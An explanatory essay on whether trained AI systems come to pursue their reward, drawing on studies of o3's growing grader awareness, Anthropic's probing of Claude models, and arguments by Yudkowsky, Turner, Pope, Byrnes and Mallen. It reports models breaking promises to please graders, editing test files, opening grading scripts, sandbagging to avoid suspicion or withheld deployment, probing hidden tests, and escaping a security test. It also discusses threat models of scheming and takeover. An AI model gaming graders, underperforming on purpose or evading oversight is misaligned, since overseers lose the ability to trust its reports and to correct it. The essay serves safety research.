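In one transcript from the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code and fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, but it shows that the model can knowingly put what the grader rewards above what its developer wants.

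Most of the reasoning about the documents was more one-sided. In the four main programming tests, the checkpoints sometimes mentioned what the grader liked but almost never what users, the leadership or the law preferred, so in many cases the model may not have weighed up a conflict. This makes the results weaker evidence that o3 would defy its developers, but they still show that its beliefs about a grader affected what it did.

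### Testing the measure on models with known aims

To check that the grader gap measures what they think it does, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published parameters. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly indicated which party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

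The measure worked less well on the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that this version had learned its aim least well, and that the original model, gpt-oss-120b, already favoured the grader. Training did move the gaps towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that a small gap in either direction does not reliably show which party a model serves.

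Højmark and colleagues got a better check from two models they had not trained. Redwood Research had trained both with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded passing a set of tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. After this training, the average grader gap had risen from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more.

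These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and for-loops on short Python problems. The cheating models generally had larger gaps on the other tests and style choices too, except for Kimi K2.5 on the promise test. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, and a trick for passing tests would not explain why a model changes its programming style to suit a grader. The larger gaps therefore suggest that the models had learned something broader than such a trick.

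### Pretraining, prompts and planted documents

The concept of a grader probably came from o3's pretraining text. This fits a strict reading of Yudkowsky's item 16, because training on reward need not have put a description of the reward into the network. But pretraining can't explain why metagaming and the grader gap increased during o3's reinforcement learning, since every checkpoint was pretrained on the same text. When asked directly, all four checkpoints also recalled almost perfectly what they had learned about the grader from the documents. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model use knowledge it already had.

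The model o3 also doesn't appear to have an exact copy of its reward function. A policy doesn't ordinarily receive its reward as an input, so it has to infer what earns reward, and o3's reasoning contains many competing guesses. A few thousand invented documents were enough to change its behaviour to suit a grader that favoured single quotation marks. Like a student's idea of what an examiner wants, its representation of the reward can be both useful and mistaken.

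Many of the tests also prompt the model to think about grading. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The late o3 checkpoint answered 4. It put the grader's preference ahead of the user's request, but the prompt had told it about the grader. The planted-document tests avoid this problem to some extent, because the model has to recall the grader's preference from memory. But ten of the 14 programming tasks were alignment dilemmas, which Højmark and colleagues added because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. Every checkpoint saw the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the rise, but they limit how far the results apply to everyday requests.

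The planted documents are the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because later checkpoints mentioned the documents' contents more often. Among the longest fifth of reasoning samples on those ten tasks, about 1% from the early checkpoint mentioned them, compared with 11% from the late one. A model that recalls the documents more often will have a larger grader gap even if it gives the grader no more weight than before. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled someone's preference, and the grader gap still grew. But this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks, too few to rule out this explanation with confidence.

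Perhaps a model that has practised a lot of programming associates code with graders more than with users or company leaders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not done so. They also searched roughly 80,000 answers for signs that models suspected the planted documents were false, and found one in which a model considered that the information about the grader might be false. The search could detect only doubts that a model had written down.

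The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run, although Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that newer models have also metagamed more as training continued. I think this run probably made o3's behaviour depend more on what it believed its grader wanted. It is difficult to say how much more, because the size of the effect varies so widely with the task.

### Unspoken grader awareness in Claude models

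Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in its Claude models' internal activity, since a model may have such thoughts without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues summarise some of this work. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 wrote guesses about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to match. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, once obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

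The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write. It adds that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

The most detailed findings are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and compared the results with simpler read-outs called linear probes. Unspoken grader awareness was common in some training environments, especially programming tasks where a model could easily exploit the grader. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card, reports it in about 24% of episodes in those high-risk environments, with about 6% involving an attempt to exploit the grader. Mostly,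 the model seemed only to expect its work to be graded, but in some cases it seemed to act in order to satisfy the grader it imagined.

Anthropic also tested whether this internal activity affects the model's behaviour. When researchers pushed the model's internal state away from the pattern for grader awareness, the model showed less of the behaviour they thought graders encouraged and earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a read-out alone, because the information about a grader seems to have influenced the output, unlike the uncertainty estimate that G. and Lindsey found in Llama's assistant version.

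But the influence was mostly on style and presentation, and suppressing the pattern didn't cause dramatic misbehaviour. The pattern was also weaker in ordinary use than in the training environments. When Anthropic made some of those environments look more like ordinary use, several of the model's coding habits changed considerably while its grader awareness fell only modestly, if at all, so something else must also have affected those habits. Another method for finding concepts inside a network failed to detect grader awareness. Anthropic thinks the concept may be too complex for that method, or that Anthropic's own way of interpreting the results may have been inadequate.

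A model can also be aware of a grader without working for its approval. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about the Claude results, which they consider consistent with their own trend but not a direct measurement of reward-seeking.

Some models go further and act on the scoring process. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints looked for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions during one task to reveal information about tests it could not see. In August 2026, METR reported that a group of OpenAI agents that had broken out of a security test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

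### Reward as an end or as a means

The grader gap doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding retraining or getting deployed. As long as a grader is present and the score matters, both kinds of model will do whatever they think the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

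In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's sandbagging test, the released o3 sometimes underperformed when a high score would have stopped its deployment. They think it did so at least partly to avoid being withheld or losing abilities, which hints that consequences matter to some models. A model that wanted only a high score on the questions in front of it would have had no reason to underperform, unless it thought the real grader was rewarding something else. Apollo Research also lists a paper titled *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Such reasoning would be natural in a model that seeks reward as a means, because it treats training as something that could change the model's later behavior.

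In principle, researchers could separate the two motives by convincing a model that a grader will score its answer but that nobody will see the score or use it to change the model. A model that wants approval for its own sake should still try to please this grader, whereas one that wants approval only for its consequences should stop trying. Convincing the model would be difficult, because a model that metagames may suspect that someone will see or use the score, and in an experiment that suspicion would probably be correct.

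## Whether a system that pursues its training signal would be safer

If the critics of item 16 are right that brains sometimes learn to pursue reward, and if AI systems will do the same, then one of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism no longer holds, because training would give a system the aim that its signal rewards. The o3 checkpoints, whose behaviour shifted with their beliefs about a grader, are some evidence that AI systems can learn to pursue reward. But almost everyone who trains an AI wants something like working code or helpful advice, and uses the reward only as a proxy for it.

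### Two gaps between designers and what they train

A designer's plan can fail in two ways. The signal may reward something other than what the designer wants, which alignment researchers call a failure of outer alignment (here, the outer gap). Or the system may come to value something other than what the signal rewards, which they call a failure of inner alignment (the inner gap). CoinRun had hardly any outer gap, since the programmers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for that, but it had a wide inner gap.

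Suppose a company wants a coaching program to get people walking. It rewards the program with one point for every 1,000 steps that a user's wristband counts. In training, supervisors watch the users, so the program can raise the count only by persuading people to walk. After release, it could persuade a user to take a daily walk, which earns 4 points, or to clip the wristband to her dog, which earns 12. If training has closed the inner gap completely, the program pursues points, so it recommends clipping the wristband to the dog. The outer gap is as wide as before, because the wristband can count steps when the user isn't exercising.

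A program with an inner gap might do better. If it had come to care about people going for walks, because a walk came before every reward it received, it would recommend the walk and give up 8 points. The two errors can therefore partly cancel, but they can also add up, as they would if the program had learned to send as many reminders as possible.

### A system aimed perfectly at its reward

Yudkowsky considers a system with no inner gap in item 18 of his list, which MIRI hosts on its website. He supposes that training has worked and that the AI wants exactly the states of the world that produce a high reward signal. He argues that such an AI would still kill people if it optimised strongly. Human operators generate the signal, so the AI could raise it by doing what they want, but also by deceiving them, corrupting them, or replacing them with something that sends the signal more dependably.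 The reward looks the same in each case, so it is not reliable evidence that the AI did what its operators wanted. He most fears that the AI would kill everyone before they could react and keep "control of your reward button forever after".

He thinks better sensors wouldn't help. If designers reward an AI for what a webcam shows, the AI can arrange the scene in front of the webcam. Nobody knows how to score the picture in a way that would guarantee the safety of people outside the frame.

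Honest and attentive raters would not solve the problem either. Suppose they give a confident wrong answer 8 out of 10 and a hesitant correct answer 6. The most accurate model of their ratings predicts an 8 for the wrong answer, so a system that maximises ratings gives that answer confidently. Because the raters make this mistake regularly, collecting more of their ratings only teaches the system the mistake more exactly.

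The argument about raters is stronger. It doesn't require a very intelligent system, and it already fits language models that learned to flatter their users. The argument about killing everyone needs two further assumptions. The first is that the AI cares about reward in the distant future, because an AI that wants only a high score on its present task has no reason to want a reward button "forever after". The second is that seizing control is more dependable than doing the work. Suppose honest work earns full reward 95% of the time, while an attempted takeover earns full reward if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 95%. No present system could expect that, but a far more capable one might.

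### Turner's answer

In his 2023 reply to the list, Turner says that designers shouldn't want an AI that mainly values its own reward, because it wouldn't value people. He sees reward as a tool for strengthening some ways of thinking over others, and denies that designers need a reward function that would be safe to maximise. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, because this brings it closer to standing. Paw-lifting isn't her goal, and she doesn't want a dog that cares only about treats.

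Yudkowsky wrote that alignment would be easier, though still not easy, if a loss function exactly captured what people want. Turner thinks this mistakes a loss, which is a source of changes to a network, for a description of a goal. He thinks a designer should ask which thoughts a reward will strengthen in the network being trained. By that standard, the coaching program's reward may be quite good, even though maximising it leads to the dog, because in training it strengthened only the habit of persuading people to walk.

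This answer relies on the right kind of inner gap, and nobody knows how to produce one deliberately. Turner largely accepts this, since his main worry is that training will instil values nobody wanted. He adds that designers don't know how to make a system care about its reward either. That point is weaker now than it was in 2023, because o3's reinforcement learning seems to have made it more responsive to graders without anyone intending it.

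He also argues that if an AI acquired a good value early, it would protect that value. In his example, an AI that cared about bananas would try to steer its later training so that it kept producing bananas. But an AI that acquired a bad value early would have the same reason to protect it.

### What developers can correct

Pope is more hopeful. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* he puts the chance of doom from AI at around 5%. He draws a lesson for developers from people's taste for ice cream: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

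Natural selection couldn't withhold the reward from one person eating one bowl of ice cream, or give that person better examples to learn from, but developers can do both when they train an AI. If a coding agent passes a test by deleting it, they can score that attempt at zero and add tasks in which deleting a test never earns a reward. Pope doesn't claim this is easy, because developers now often use reward functions learned from data and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

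One reader asked whether Pope was telling developers to use the true reward function. Pope replied that he was only denying that the ice cream example shows the kind of failure that should worry them, and wasn't proposing anything. Another reader objected that AI agents will eventually face situations outside their curated training data. If the agents keep learning there, the reader argued, developers will have chosen how the agents get rewarded but not which actions earn a reward, and much the same was true of natural selection.

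Optimists also point out that developers can give feedback much sooner than selection did. In one online exchange, a sceptic estimated that it takes about 50 years to measure someone's fitness, roughly long enough to count their grandchildren, while a large training run takes about 5 months. The sceptic thought this 120-fold difference was less impressive than it sounds, given how much an AI can read and think in 5 months.

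A more serious difficulty is that training can correct only behaviour that lowers the score. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely stopped the CoinRun agent from always running right, because doing so then lowered its reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may not work on a system that seeks the grader's approval. Such a system works out what the new levels reward and does that. It scores as well as a system that shares its designers' aims, so training has nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from earlier work, in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Pope's remedy therefore seems better suited to odd habits like running right than to a system that pursues its training signal.

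### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes accepts that lifetime learning is the better comparison for AI training, but he doubts that designing a system in detail lets anyone foresee what it will want. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, hoping that people will have high inclusive genetic fitness. She writes the learning algorithm and chooses each innate drive for a sensible reason, such as pain to keep people from injury and a reward for sweetness to get them to eat sugary food. She tests her humans on the savannah, makes some adjustments, and leaves them alone.

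Modern people would surprise Ev. Some refuse to walk under ladders or care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. She gave them a drive to explore their surroundings, and they stay indoors exploring video game worlds. Some dislike parts of her design and change them, taking Ozempic to reduce hunger or Adderall to concentrate. Byrnes grants that it's easy to say in hindsight that Ev should have seen all this coming.

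Ev had an important disadvantage because she never stepped in again, whereas a company can retrain its system next month. Byrnes answers that people will probably, sooner or later, let some AIs act and invent things without detailed human knowledge or approval. His warning applies most to a system that runs for a long time between corrections and can greatly change its surroundings in the meantime. It also doesn't depend on how well the learners pursue reward. Even if everyone had pursued exactly the rewards that Ev installed, people would still have invented things she didn't expect, such as ice cream and video games.

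### Motives that get themselves reinforced

Alex Mallen, who studies misaligned AI, asks which motives would survive training. He uses what he calls the behavioural selection model, which he summarises in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. A motive leads a system to act, and some results of the action determine how much the motive influences the system's later behaviour. Motives that lead to their own reinforcement become stronger, much as gene variants spread if they lead to more copies of themselves.

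In training, a coding agent writes a program, a grader runs tests on it, and the agent gets a reward if the program passes. Training then strengthens whatever reasoning produced the program. The company deploys the version of the agent that does best, and the strengthened reasoning shapes its work for customers. The agent's goal can be any step in this causal chain.

| Kind of motive | What the agent wants | Why it writes code that passes |
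|---|---|---|
| Mixture of drives | Working programs, tidy code, no error messages | Each drive usually leads to code that passes |
| Reward-seeking | A high reward for this task | Passing earns the reward |
| Influence-seeking | To be the reasoning that runs in the deployed agent | Training and the company keep what scores well |
| Scheming | Something it can get only by having that influence, such as power years later | It has to survive training first |

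Reward-seeking and influence-seeking are both kinds of fitness-seeking, because their aim is selection itself or something that leads almost directly to it.

Suppose that agents with any of these motives pass 95% of the tests, while an agent that wants to write the shortest possible program passes 60%. Training will weaken the desire for short programs, but it won't favor any one of the other motives, because they all score the same. An agent that wanted to give users working code would also do well, as long as the tests were accurate. If some tests were flawed, it would score lower than agents willing to exploit the flaws.

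Something other than the score must then determine which motive emerges. Mallen suggests that a single goal that applies to every task has an advantage over a mixture of drives, because training reinforces it in more situations. Schemers have such a goal too, but they must also reason that they should seek fitness only while it serves their long-term purpose. This reasoning never changes what they do in training, so it might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Joe Carlsmith also thinks the extra reasoning could weigh heavily against scheming, but he counts the very large number of goals that could lead a system to scheme in its favor. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he weighs both considerations and estimates a probability of about 25% for scheming, assuming the model pursues goals and understands its own situation.

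One commenter on Mallen's essay questions whether fitness-seeking makes a system simpler at all. A coding agent that pursues a high score still has to know how to sort a list and how to handle an empty file. Suppose it needs 1,000 such pieces of knowledge, whatever its goal. If the goal of fitness only replaces one further rule, "do well in evaluations", the system is no simpler, because the goal is as complex as the rule it replaces.

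The commenter concedes that the case would be stronger if the wish also helped the agent discover how to do well. It probably wouldn't on a familiar task, but on an unfamiliar one, where the agent has no habit to follow, guessing what the grader checks could give it an answer. *Physics of RL* assumed such an advantage, and the rise in o3's reasoning about graders is at least compatible with it.

### Selection as something a model can represent

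Byrnes, Turner and Pope moved the argument from fitness to reward because brains never receive a signal about their fitness. Influence-seeking makes fitness relevant again, because AI systems are selected as well as rewarded. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how common this selection has become. During training, developers can run many copies of a model at once and continue only with those that earned reward. After release, customers rehire copies that have finished a job for them, and platforms ban copies that break their rules.

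Training usually selects the motives that earn the most reward, but not always. Mallen's example is clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single step of training can change a model. Suppose, as a simplification, that a reward above 5 strengthens the reasoning behind it no more than a reward of 5 does. A gamble with a 10% chance of 100 points has an expected reward of 10, so a reward-seeker prefers it to a certain 5. On average, though, the gamble strengthens the reasoning behind it by only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 5 for the certain reward. Training would therefore favour a motive aimed at its own reinforcement over one aimed at reward.

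A further question is whether a trained system will come to pursue its own selection. Ancestral humans couldn't have done this, because they had no concept of natural selection. Before its reinforcement learning begins, a language model can read about how companies train, test and retire AI systems, so training can attach a motive to a concept the model already has. Ancestral humans' indifference to fitness is therefore poor evidence about such a model. Modern people who understand fitness and ignore it are a closer comparison. But most of them learned about it after their main wants had formed, and their brains didn't reward them for acting on it, whereas a model might be rewarded thousands of times for reasoning about its own selection.

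So far there is little evidence that models seek influence. The released version of o3 sometimes underperformed when a high score would have blocked its deployment. This hints at influence-seeking, but other motives could explain it.

### The dangers of each kind

Most researchers who worry about these motives consider schemers the most dangerous. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, 2026) describes the classic schemer as an intelligent adversary whose instances all share one goal, which they can achieve only by controlling all the world's resources. Such a schemer has strong reason to behave well until it can take control.

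A reward-seeker wants much less. It cares about reward in its current episode (the set of actions that share a reward), and developers could satisfy it with few resources. An instance assigned to check another's work would report sabotage to earn its own reward. A reward-seeker would also probably reveal its motive. If developers truthfully offered it control over its own reward inside a sealed-off computer, a pure reward-seeker that believed them would set the reward to the maximum, even knowing that they would then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker would decline because it wants to stay in use. It resembles a schemer in this respect but doesn't plan as far ahead.

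Reward-seekers could still do a great deal of harm, and the most immediate harm doesn't require them to rebel. A system that tries to do well only where someone might check will produce work that looks better than it is, which Mallen compares to a Potemkin village. He expects this to damage research on AI safety more than research on making AI more capable, where experiments and benchmarks expose poor work fairly quickly. A company could then develop powerful systems while relying on safety research that was mostly superficial. This seems the best supported of the dangers, since current models already exploit faulty tests and play down problems in their own work.

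The other risks are more speculative. Someone could turn a reward-seeker against its developers by offering it more reward than they do. Its aims might also change during deployment if one instance adopted an ambitious goal and passed it to others through shared memory. Højmark and colleagues add that when no grader is present, seeking reward gives such a system no reason to do what its developers intend. Some reward-seekers might behave as though a grader were always watching, but others might act on whatever other motives they had. A takeover could also eventually become the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward, especially for a system that treated its whole deployment as one long episode and so had time to carry out a plan.

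A system with a mixture of drives is harder to assess, because its safety depends on which drives it has. Mallen suspects that crude habits, such as writing the expected answer into a program to satisfy a faulty test, are less dangerous than fitness-seeking. They involve little ambition and tend to break down in unfamiliar conditions. Yudkowsky would presumably be less reassured, since his main example of a mixture of drives is people, who invented contraception even though evolution had selected them for genetic fitness. But a mixture could include real concern for users, as in the coaching program that learned to care about walks. Such a system would probably be safer than one that pursued its training signal perfectly.

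Developers who found a reward-seeker could also make their position worse by training it until the signs of misalignment disappeared. This might produce a system that shared their aims, but it might equally produce an influence-seeker or a schemer, either of which would have learned that systems showing such signs get replaced.
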